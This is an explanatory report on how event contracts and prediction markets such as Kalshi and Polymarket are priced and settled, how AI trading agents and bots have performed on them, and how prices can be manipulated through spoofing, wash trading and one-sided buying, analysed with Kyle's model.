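# Autonomous AI traders in event contract and prediction markets: manipulation, information leakage and US rules

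## How event contracts are traded, priced and settled

An event contract is a financial contract that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A prediction market is a venue where event contracts trade and whose prices people read as probabilities. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a contract trading at 60 cents suggests a market estimate of a 60% chance of the event. People trade on elections, interest rates, the weather, album releases and, above all, sport. Some traders are now AI trading agents, which are software programs built on an AI model that gather information, decide on trades and place orders without a person approving each one. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, oversees the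 exchanges that list these contracts.

### From listing to payout

An exchange might list a contract on the question "Will company A release its next AI model by 31 March?" The exchange writes the question, sets the deadline and names a settlement source, which is the person, publication, dataset or vote that determines whether the contract pays. Here it might be the company's website. A US exchange can then certify to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law and open trading without prior review, though the CFTC can still bar some kinds of contract as contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service counted an average of five new event contracts a year on registered exchanges between 2006 and 2020. In 2025, registered exchanges listed about 1,600.

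Traders on a prediction market set prices through an order book, which lists their offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks). The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, contrasts this with legal sports betting, where the gaming company typically controls the odds. If the highest bid for a Yes contract on company A is 50 cents and the lowest ask is 52 cents, the two-cent gap is the spread. A trader who buys at once for 52 cents is the taker, and the trader whose order was waiting in the book is the maker. Market makers are firms that keep both a bid and an ask in the book all day and try to earn the spread. Each Yes contract has a matching No contract, so when one trader puts up 52 cents for a new Yes, another puts up 48 cents for the No, and the full dollar is held for the winner.

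Exchanges make their money from fees. Kalshi, the largest US venue, set out its fee formula in a 2022 filing: 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. The fee is highest when the price is 50 cents and shrinks as the price approaches zero or $1. River Markets, a commercial guide to the venues, lists the same 7% rate for takers in 2026 and about a quarter of that rate for makers.

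After the deadline, the exchange checks the settlement source and pays $1 for each Yes contract or each No contract, depending on the outcome. Kalshi charges no fee for settlement. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that 98.6% of the Kalshi contracts past their closing date had settled with a definite yes or no, although a disputed ruling can still decide who gets the money. Holders can also sell to the highest bidder at any time before the close.

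### What a 52-cent price means

Suppose a trader believes there is a 60% chance that the company will release the model, and buys 100 Yes contracts at 52 cents each. The contracts cost $52, and the fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.52 × 0.48 = $1.7472, which rounds up to $1.75. If the company releases the model, the trader collects $100, for a profit of $46.25. If it does not, the trader loses $53.75. The expected profit is 0.6 × 46.25 − 0.4 × 53.75 = $6.25, a little under 12% of the amount spent.

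That sum depends on the trader being right about the 60%. The purchase breaks even, on average, at a true chance of 53.75%. A sceptic who sells at the 50-cent bid, which amounts to buying No for 50 cents, pays the same $1.75 fee and comes out ahead on average only if the chance is below 48.25%. Anyone who puts the chance between those two figures has no reason to take either quote, so even with sensible traders on both sides, this market narrows the probability only to a range 5.5 points wide.

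A deeper reason to read the price loosely is that it reflects money as well as opinion. Say 100 traders hold $100 each and stake all of it. Fifty-two of them put the chance of release at 60%, and the other 48 put it at 10%. At 52 cents the optimists can buy exactly 10,000 Yes contracts, and the pessimists, paying 48 cents, can buy exactly 10,000 No contracts. The market clears at 52 cents, yet the traders' average belief is 36%. Le cites the economist Charles Manski's 2006 work for the general point that prices need not equal average beliefs. Prices can also differ from beliefs because a contract that settles in a year ties up cash until then, so someone who is nearly certain of the result may still refuse to pay 97 cents for it.

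### Informed traders, noise traders and liquidity

An informed trader knows something about the event that the price does not yet reflect. This trader could be an engineer at company A or an outsider who has read the public evidence more closely than other traders. A noise trader bets for fun or out of loyalty to a team, so their orders carry no information about the event.

A market maker cannot tell informed traders from uninformed ones, so it has to set prices that allow for both. Albert Kyle modeled this problem in 1985, as did Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In a simplified version, suppose public evidence puts the chance of an event at 50%. Of every 100 traders who arrive, 2 know the outcome and the other 98 toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. On average, 51 of the 100 will buy if the event is going to happen, and 49 will buy if it is not. A single buy order therefore raises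 the estimated chance from 50% to 51%, and a market maker who wants to break even has to ask 51 cents and bid 49. If 10 of every 100 traders are informed, the break-even quotes are 55 and 45 cents.

Trades by informed traders bring their information into prices, but they also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Noise traders, who trade without useful information, bear this cost. Without them, a market maker would lose money on every trade and leave the market, and informed traders would have nobody to trade with.

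Research only partly shows who plays which role on the real venues. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reviews studies of Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. One identifies a small group of persistently skilled traders whose trading is associated with more accurate later prices. Another finds that profits are concentrated in few accounts and that traders who post orders have an advantage over those who accept them. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) says New York City Council investigators reported in November 2026 that individual accounts had highly disproportionate net losses compared with institutional ones. This is consistent with amateurs making the uninformed trades, but the findings are preliminary, and informed traders can also lose money.

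Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much. If the book on company A holds 300 Yes contracts for sale at 52 cents, 400 at 53 and 300 at 55, someone who buys 1,000 at once pays 53.3 cents on average and drives the last traded price to 55. In a deeper book, the same order would barely move the price. Venues pay for depth. According to Polymarket's *Fees*, the venue's taker fees fund rebates to market makers to encourage deeper liquidity and tighter spreads.

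### Kalshi and the two Polymarkets

Kalshi is a designated contract market, the CFTC's term for an exchange registered to list futures, swaps and event contracts. Polymarket began as a crypto venue, where traders use digital wallets under pseudonyms and pay in USDC, a token designed to hold the value of one dollar. It now also runs a separate US exchange. According to River Markets' *Polymarket US fees and offerings* (2026), Polymarket bought a licensed exchange, QCEX, in July 2025 and relaunched for US traders that December.

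| | Kalshi | Polymarket (crypto) | Polymarket US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | CFTC-regulated exchange | Global platform, closed to US persons | CFTC-regulated exchange |
| Traders pay in | US dollars | USDC, on the Polygon blockchain | US dollars |
| Taker fee rate | 7% | 3–7% by category; geopolitics free | 4–7% by category |
| Maker fee rate | About 1.75% | None, plus rebates | None, plus rebates at high volume |

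The crypto venue's public records are more detailed than the Kalshi data that Le used, which give the price, size, side and time of each trade. The crypto venue's records also link every trade to the buyer's and seller's wallets, so researchers can follow one account for years, although one person may control several wallets.

Combined monthly trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, Pew Research Center). Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which about $68 billion was parlays (Gouker 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). Kalshi dominates the field, with 80.5% of the $19.46 billion total in one late-September week (ReadWrite 2026, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*).

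Headline volume overstates how much traders spend because it counts each contract at its full $1 payout, whatever the buyer paid. Volume across all venues reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, but traders paid only $22.7 billion for the contracts, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), which summarises data from the venture capital firm a16z. Open interest, the value of contracts still awaiting a result, stood at $3.1 billion. Parlays, which Kalshi calls combos, widen the gap between volume and spending. A parlay pays only if several separate outcomes all come true, so it can cost a fraction of a cent and still count as a dollar of volume. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on one September Saturday, long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion volume on stakes of $4.1 million. That is roughly $280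 of volume for every dollar staked.

Most of the volume is in sports contracts. They account for more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, according to a figure the Congressional Research Service cited in June 2026, and made up about 38% of volume on Polymarket's crypto venue in the year to February 2026, according to River Markets. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) calculates that the whole of the 2026 US midterm elections drew $2.7 billion on the two platforms, less than Kalshi's volume on that single Saturday. Technology contracts draw even less, with the Tech category making up 1.1% of the $23.7 billion in Polymarket purchases that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed. The industry's totals are therefore a poor guide to how deep the order book is on a contract about an AI model.

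### How accurate the prices are

Researchers judge these prices partly by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. In a well-calibrated market, events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make prices useful. If 40% of all contracts end up paying, a market that priced every contract at 40 cents would be perfectly calibrated, but its prices couldn't be used to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

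The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Le applied both measures to 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, sports prices differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and political prices by 11.7 points, far more than any other category. Politics still had the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, because political prices separated the events that happened from those that did not much better, even though they were too close to 50 cents.

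To measure that compression Le fitted a curve that converts prices into observed frequencies:

logit(true chance) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

If the intercept a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices need no correction, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50 cents. For Kalshi's political contracts about a week before settlement, the slope was 1.83, so a 70-cent price corresponded to a chance of about 83%. For sports contracts, the slope stayed between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last two days before the close but reached 1.74 more than a month before it. Weather prices were too far from 50 cents when little time remained.

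The number of trades makes these results look more certain than they are, because thousands of trades on one election all depend on the same result. The political trades on Kalshi came from only about 850 separate events. When Le accounted for this, about half of the variation in slopes was estimation noise. The political pattern remained after this correction and also appears on Polymarket.

Le left out prices below 5 and above 95 cents, where a small error in probability makes a large difference to returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied prices at both extremes, using 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Betting markets have long shown a favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Polymarket buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost 19.3% of their money before fees, and buyers who paid 90 cents or more gained 0.83%. The loss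 on long shots is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from −47% to +8% and the average becomes a gain of 4.1% when related contracts count as a single event. The gain on favourites holds up under each way of counting.

This evidence suggests that sports prices on the day before a game can be read as nearly accurate probabilities, but that political prices some weeks before the event are too close to 50. Both datasets end before most of the growth of 2026, so they can't be used to measure how the newest traders, human or automated, have changed prices.

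### Three ways to profit

Apart from earning the spread as a market maker, a trader can make money on the company A contract in three ways. First, the trader can have better grounds than the market for thinking that the chance is 60% rather than 52%, whether from careful reading or a leak from inside the company. Second, the trader can manipulate the price by buying at 52 cents, pushing the quote to 58 with large orders or a false rumour, and selling to people who mistake the jump for news. Third, a trader who holds Yes contracts can influence the outcome by hastening the release or swaying whoever rules on whether it counted as one.

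## What AI trading agents do and how well they trade

An AI trading agent usually tries to profit by estimating the chance of an event more accurately than the market does. It also has to choose a contract, a price and an amount, and publicly reported results for this whole task have been poor so far. In the most detailed test with real money, six agents traded on Kalshi for eight weeks and all six lost money. Much simpler programs, some of which make no forecasts, have earned millions of dollars on Polymarket.

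### One trading cycle

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step how such an agent works. The software calls a language model every 15 to 45 minutes, and each call starts one trading cycle.

At the start of each cycle, a program fetches the current bids, asks and settlement rules from the exchange and credits any contracts that have paid out. It then gives the model a text listing the agent's cash, open positions and recent gains and losses, along with a summary of what its winning and losing trades had in common. The model can then search the web. For the company A contract, it might look for press reports, job adverts or a note in the company's documentation. Its instructions are to turn what it finds into a probability, check the conditions under which each side of the contract pays, and trade only if the expected profit after fees is positive.

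As before, a contract bought at 52 cents costs 53.75 cents with the fee, so a model that puts the chance at 60% expects a profit of 6.25 cents. The agent still has to decide how many to buy. A standard answer is the Kelly criterion, a formula that maximises the long-run growth of an account if the probabilities are right. For an event contract, the share of the account to stake is

f = (q − c) / (1 − c),

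where q is the estimated chance and c is the cost of a contract in dollars, fee included. Here f = 0.0625 / 0.4625, or about 13.5%. An agent with $10,000 would spend $1,350 on roughly 2,500 contracts, which is more than many order books hold near the quoted price. The formula is also unforgiving of bad estimates, since an overconfident forecast produces an oversized bet. Zhang and colleagues left the amount to the models but capped spending on any one market at 15% of the account.

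When the model issues an order, the surrounding program checks that the account has enough money for it and that it is within the cap, then sends it to the exchange. The order can still fail if nobody is offering contracts at that price. Last, the model can write notes. It keeps no memory between calls, so only these notes and the account summary carry over to the next cycle.

An agent's notes can also carry its mistakes forward. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied agents that trade crypto and found one that had opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, which it was still citing three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, but the correlation is weak (−0.20), and losing money may prompt more note-taking.

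### How much the software decides

Many automated traders are bots that apply a fixed rule written by a programmer, with no language model involved. One Polymarket wallet, known as 0x8dxd, reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month (Chepkova, 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*). It traded contracts on whether Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies would rise over the next 15 minutes, and bought whenever Polymarket's price lagged behind a move on the larger crypto exchanges. Polymarket introduced a taker fee on these contracts in January 2026. The wallet's win rate later fell from 98% to 54.7%, according to a report for the crypto investment firm IOSG Ventures (Jeff, 2026, *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*).

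Other products use a language model to write the rules but not to apply them. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes one that the investing app Public announced with Kalshi in September 2026. A customer tells Public's chatbot what they want, such as buying a certain contract if the odds of an interest rate cut pass some level. The chatbot turns the request into a visual plan, which runs as fixed code once the customer approves it. The code can't trade outside the approved conditions, so a misread news story can't change the strategy halfway through. The code also can't react to anything the customer didn't foresee.

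The agents in Prediction Arena had much more freedom. They chose what to buy, when and why, within their spending limits, and no person could override a trade. Polystrat, which the software company Valory launched on Polymarket in February 2026, offers the public something similar. It trades around the clock for the user who owns it and made more than 4,200 trades in about its first month, according to CoinDesk's *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* (2026). Public's agent and Polystrat both count as AI trading agents because they place orders without a person approving each one. But the customer's part in the decision is very different, which may affect who is liable for a bad trade.

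### Six models with $10,000 each

Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each in real Kalshi accounts and let them trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every model had the same instructions, web search tool and list of 29 contract series, covering finance, crypto, weather, politics, entertainment, sport and AI. Together they made 2,916 trades.

| Model | Trades | Return by 14 February | Return by 9 March | Settled positions that made money |
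|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 361 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint (xAI) | 424 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 452 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 886 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 664 | −25.3% | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 129 | −26.8% | −30.8% | 15.4% |

Together, the six accounts lost $14,368, or 24% of their money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's results depended mainly on the accuracy of its first trade in a market, and that the amount of research made no visible difference. The table only partly supports this. The two models with the lowest success rates finished last, but GLM-4.7 finished first even though fewer than a third of its settled positions made money.

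Luck may explain much of the models' ranking, because each model ran only once and many of its bets won or lost together. On 6 February the Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5%, after 17 days of correct calls on weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% in one afternoon when several related positions settled against it.

The test was also narrower than the list of contracts suggests. Weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so Zhang and colleagues describe the Kalshi part as largely a weather-forecasting benchmark. In those markets, an AI model with web search was competing against anyone who had built a proper weather model. The researchers also revised the agents' common instructions as they saw the agents fail, so conditions changed over the eight weeks.

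A more basic handicap was that the agents could not leave orders waiting in the book. They had to accept the quotes on offer, so they paid the spread and the higher taker fee each time. Zhang and colleagues put the usual spread at 2 to 5 cents. If the bid is 48 cents and the ask is 52, an agent that buys 100 contracts pays $52 plus a $1.75 fee. If it then sells them at the same quotes, it gets back $48 minus another $1.75. It has lost $7.50, or 14% of its outlay, without any change in the odds. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, so these costs must account for some of the losses, though the results don't show how much.

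From 9 February the same six models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole venue for contracts. Their average loss over four weeks was only 1.1%, and the largest was 2.7%. Together they made 481 trades, at about a third of the daily rate on Kalshi, and Grok 4.1 Fast made none. Grok 4.20 made money on 71.4% of its settled positions, but made only 18 trades. The researchers could not tell whether the better results came from the agents choosing better markets or from Polymarket's prices suiting them better.

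The comparison with Kalshi probably overstates the gap. The paper gives an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% for the same four weeks, but its table implies that the accounts lost about 10% of their starting capital between 15 February and 9 March. If so, more than half of the 22.6% loss would have to have occurred in the six days before 15 February.

Four newer models joined for the last three days and traded with simulated money. Their results ranged from a 10% loss for Claude Opus 4.6 to a 6% gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both on Polymarket. Three days is too short to separate skill from chance. Newer models have superseded all six original models, so the original models' losses are evidence of how AI agents traded in early 2026 under one rather restrictive design.

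### Replayed markets and large fleets

Prediction Arena did not compare the models with a simple trader. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) makes that comparison by replaying recorded Kalshi order books, so that different programs can trade the same market. Its first release covers four events from January 2026: a Bitcoin price, the high temperature in New York, and two football markets. Each program started each event with $1,000 and could act every five minutes.

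GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model that was already old by then, lost 2.77% overall. A program that picked trades at random lost 0.13%. A fixed rule gained 1.67% by buying when a price fell well below its recent average and selling when it rose well above. The language model lost more than the random trader because it bought and sold 25 times as many contracts. Their losses per contract were similar, at 5.3 cents for the model and 6.2 cents for the random trader. The fixed rule's profit is also weak evidence that the rule works, since $64 of the $67 came from the Bitcoin market. A replay also can't show how other traders would have responded to the program's orders.

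Barton and colleagues studied far more agents, although none of the agents traded event contracts. In one system, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and a language model traded each account in a market of 12 memecoins (tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity). The median account lost about half its money, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, which would ruin most active strategies.

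The other system ran from June to August 2026 and traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price that have no expiry date. Most accounts traded simulated money at live prices. In one four-day window, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents made money overall, compared with 53% of the humans. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, but the simulation left out some costs of real trading, so the agents would probably have done worse in a real market.

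Settings outside the model explained much of the agents' behavior. The typical agent borrowed at five times its stake in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, because a risk slider largely fixed the amount. Agents saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets, and they picked the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Automatically attaching a stop-loss and a profit target to every trade improved results by 0.39% per position, more than any change to the wording of the instructions did. A program also decides which markets an event-contract agent sees, so the agent's results may depend as much on that program as on the model.

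Better models might not have helped these fleets much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models in June 2026 and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running the test cost $8.25 with the cheapest model and $203.61 with the most expensive. But the test covered only crypto prices over a few hours, which may be largely unpredictable. Careful reading can help more with questions about elections or product launches, and the test didn't measure how current models would do on those.

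### Why a good forecast can lose money

Language models have done better on tests that require only probability forecasts. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 benchmark on which models did far worse than human experts, and a 2024 study in which the pooled forecasts of several models rivalled those of a human crowd. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, an agent that forecasts only as well as the crowd has no reason to expect a profit from trading against it.

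The company A contract shows why. The agent estimates a 60% chance, and the midpoint between the bid and the ask is 51 cents. If the agent's errors are typically as large as the market's, and independent of them, the best estimate is halfway between the two, at 55.5%. The expected profit on a contract that costs 53.75 cents is then 1.75 cents instead of 6.25, and the Kelly stake falls from 13.5% of the account to 3.8%. An agent that doesn't adjust its own estimate will bet the most where its errors are largest. If the agent is so much less accurate than the market that its estimate should get less than about 30% of the weight, it should not buy at all.

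Price matters as much as accuracy. A trader who pays 50 cents per contract and is right 55% of the time earns 5 cents per contract on average before fees, while one who pays 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper in which the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova found this pattern across 222 million prediction market trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, but automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million.

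Timing explained roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. On average, they entered more than eight days before a contract resolved, while casual traders entered about three days before, when prices had already moved towards the eventual outcome. Most of the rest came from earning the spread and placing orders better. No group of traders picked the correct outcome more often than implied by the prices they paid.

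*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, also found that traders who post orders do better than those who accept them. The agents in Prediction Arena could only accept orders. Equally skilled agents that could post orders might have lost less, although a posted order can go unfilled or be filled by a better-informed trader.

### Profits that need no forecast

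Some bots look for arbitrage, a trade that profits from inconsistent prices without forecasting the event. Suppose an exchange lists two contracts on company A, one on a release by 31 March and another on a release by 30 June. Any release by March also counts as a release by June, so Yes on June should never cost less than Yes on March. If a trader can buy No on March for 50 cents and Yes on June for 47 cents, the pair costs 97 cents. It pays $2 if the release comes between the two deadlines and $1 otherwise, so the trader gains at least 3 cents before fees whatever the company does.

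Saguillo and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that arbitrage traders took about $40 million from Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, as Chepkova reports. According to Craig in DL News, the study concentrated on trades with a guaranteed profit, and the researchers thought other kinds of arbitrage were probably going on too. One example is trading on a semi-final result that should change the price of a contract on the final.

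The opportunities can vanish in a fraction of a second, which favours a short program over a language model that takes time to read and reason. The $40 million therefore mostly measures what simple, fast bots can earn. Language models could still help find pairs of contracts whose wording links them less obviously. Fees also limit profits. At Kalshi's taker rate, the two purchases in the example would cost about 3.5 cents in fees, turning the gain into a small loss.

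### How much trading is automated

A trade record shows an account, a price and a time, but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model placed the order. Researchers therefore infer automation from how often an account trades. Della Vedova counted a Polymarket wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or made 1,000 trades in all. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino applied his rule to every wallet active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The bots made a combined profit of $131 million, and the other wallets lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 bot accounts, and most of the bots lost money.

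These bot-like wallets were about 5% of all wallets and produced 75% of Polymarket's volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Trading was just as concentrated in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, according to account-level data in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026). Users with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of all users and produced 78.7% of dollar volume. The markets were open for about a month before election day, so these users averaged over 150 trades a day, which few people would manage by hand. As a group they earned 1.5%, while people who traded only once lost 56%. Those returns depend heavily on a single election, in which the frequent traders mostly backed the winner.

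Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) gives a higher share of very active accounts. Pew followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks. Of these, 11% made at least 1,000 trades, and the typical account in that group lost around $140. Pew sampled accounts from recent trades in ten busy markets, so frequent traders were more likely to be included.

Roughly three-quarters of volume comes from accounts that trade at a pace suggesting automation. This figure has errors in both directions. Some of the accounts belong to busy humans, and others hold money from people who pay a service to copy a bot's trades. The volume total is also unreliable. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports Columbia University researchers' estimate that an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years was artificial,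 with users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts.

Della Vedova's frequency test is even less useful for finding AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5, the busiest model in Prediction Arena, made 886 Kalshi trades in 57 days, or about 16 a day. The test would have classed all six of those accounts as human.

The crypto press widely repeats the claim that AI agents account for 30% of Polymarket. In January, Noda (2026) wrote in *The Great Prediction War*, a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden, that AI agents executed over 30% of all trades. In March, the CoinDesk article on Polystrat put the figure at more than 30% of wallets and credited an analytics platform called LayerHub. The share of trades and the share of wallets can be very different, because 5% of wallets can produce 75% of the volume on Polymarket. CoinDesk doesn't explain how LayerHub distinguished AI agents from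 other bots, or what period the figure covers. At best, the figure is the share of wallets that looked automated to one firm, and it isn't a sound estimate of how many language models are trading.

In the same article, Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch, told CoinDesk that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, compared with less than half that share of human traders. Jeff later misreported this share of profitable agents as a 37% return. The figure for human traders is also doubtful. Akey and colleagues found that about 69% of Polymarket traders had lost money since 2022, as Silverman and colleagues report, so up to 31% had not. Against that benchmark, the agents' lead after roughly one month of trading is about six percentage points.

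## Price manipulation: moving the odds without changing the event

Price manipulation means trading, or placing orders, to move a price away from what the evidence supports. The manipulator does not interfere with the event and often expects to lose money on the trades. Economists disagree about how well this works. In busy election markets, other traders have mostly reversed the price change within minutes or hours. In an experiment that modestly moved prices in hundreds of small markets, more than half of the change remained two months later.

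### Why anyone would pay to move a price

Moving a thinly traded price can be cheap. In the earlier order-book example, someone bought 1,000 Yes contracts on company A for about $550, including fees, and lifted the price from 52 cents to 55. If the true chance of a release is 51%, the contracts are worth $510 on average, so moving the price costs the buyer about $40 on average.

The buyer might recover that $40 through a linked position. If the buyer also holds 20,000 Yes contracts on another venue, where market makers copy the first venue's price, a three-cent rise there is worth up to $600. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, break such schemes into a trigger (the deliberate trade), a nexus (the price movement) and a target (the position that gains from it). Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, report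 that during the 1916 presidential race, stories circulated that a financial agent was manipulating the betting odds to influence asset prices.

Other manipulators want to mislead the people who read the odds. On 15 October 2004, a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin, fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. The trader put in about $20,000. The *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, reported the crash. The price soon recovered and nobody established the motive, but Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack could count as a success if the aim was publicity.

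A manipulator can also profit by selling to traders who think the price rose because of new information. Rhode and Strumpf cite a 1992 model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale in which this works even on rational traders, because a large buyer might really have such information. AI agents that treat the price as evidence could be fooled the same way.

### Spoofing, wash trading and one-sided buying

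Spoofing means placing orders the trader plans to cancel before anyone accepts them, so that the order book shows demand that isn't there. Bettors did something similar in New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944. They offered bets at odds away from the market and withdrew the offer when someone accepted. People called this the "Old Tammany Trick", after Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic party machine.

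In wash trading, the same person or group is on both sides of a trade. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the CFTC's definition, which covers trades that give the appearance of purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". US law prohibits wash trading. It raises the reported volume, which many people take as a sign of how many traders support a price.

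In sustained one-sided trading, the manipulator keeps buying, or keeps selling, whatever the price. The trades are real, and the manipulator can lose money on them. This looks just like the trading of a bettor with strong convictions and plenty of money, and differs only in its purpose, which matters for the legal test.

### Kyle's model of one round of trading

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how far a price should move in response to orders when nobody knows who sent them. In the one-period version, a single insider knows the contract's value v and places an order for x contracts. Noise traders buy or sell a random net amount u. Market makers see only the total, x + u, and competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of v.

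Before trading, v has a mean of p₀ and a variance of Σ₀, while u has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Both follow normal distributions. If each contract of net buying raises the price by λ, the insider expects to make (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is highest at

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ.

At that amount, the insider's own buying closes half the gap between the old price and the true value. Market makers know that the insider trades this way, and they choose the λ that best predicts v from the total order flow. Only one value is consistent with both sides' choices:

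p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = √Σ₀ / 2σ.

The price is therefore the prior mean plus λ times net order flow. λ is larger when the insider is likely to know a lot, and it falls as noise trading rises.

For an event contract, v can stand for the probability that a fully informed person would give. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents, v typically differs from it by 10 cents, and noise traders' net orders are typically about 1,000 contracts. Then λ is 10 / 2,000, or half a cent per 100 contracts. An insider who knows the contract is worth 60 cents buys 1,000 contracts. On average, the price rises to 55 cents and the insider makes $50.

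One round of informed trading removes half of the prior variance, which here falls from 100 to 50 and cuts the typical pricing error from 10 cents to about 7. The amount of noise trading doesn't affect this reduction. If noise trading doubles to 2,000 contracts, λ halves, the insider buys 2,000, and the price still rises to 55 on average. But the insider's profit doubles to $100 because the extra noise hides a larger order. Kyle notes that noise would affect accuracy if the insider were risk averse, since a cautious insider wouldn't double the bet.

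### How a manipulator can make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added to a model of this kind a manipulator who cares about profit but also wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. They found that the average target has no effect on prices, because market makers expect a push of that size and allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it works like extra noise and makes information more profitable.

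The numbers above can illustrate the argument in simplified form. Suppose anyone can learn the true value by doing $60 of research. With 1,000 contracts of noise, trading on that knowledge earns only $50, so nobody does the research and the typical error stays at 10 cents. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders then double the total noise, trading on the knowledge earns $100, so someone does the research and the typical error falls to 7 cents. The manipulator loses $75 on average, which covers most of the informed trader's earnings.

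The manipulator can still move the price on a particular day. In this example, buying 2,000 contracts raises it by five cents, whatever the truth. Hanson's Overcoming Bias blog post explaining the result, *Rah Price Manipulators*, distinguishes this price change, seen after the fact, from the effect expected beforehand. Averaged over everything that traders might know or want, the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate. But a reader who relies on one price on the day somebody manipulates it may still be misled.

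The result also depends on several assumptions. Other traders must know that a manipulator may be present and how manipulators behave on average, and they need enough money to bet against the manipulation. As Hanson and Oprea (2004) said of an earlier version, the model also assumes that traders are risk neutral and that effort can produce better information. That last assumption could easily fail for the company A contract. If only a few employees know the release date, outside research won't uncover it, and a larger reward mainly gives those employees more reason to trade. The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't account for harm to someone who acts on the distorted price a week before an informed trader arrives.

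### Tests in the laboratory and on elections

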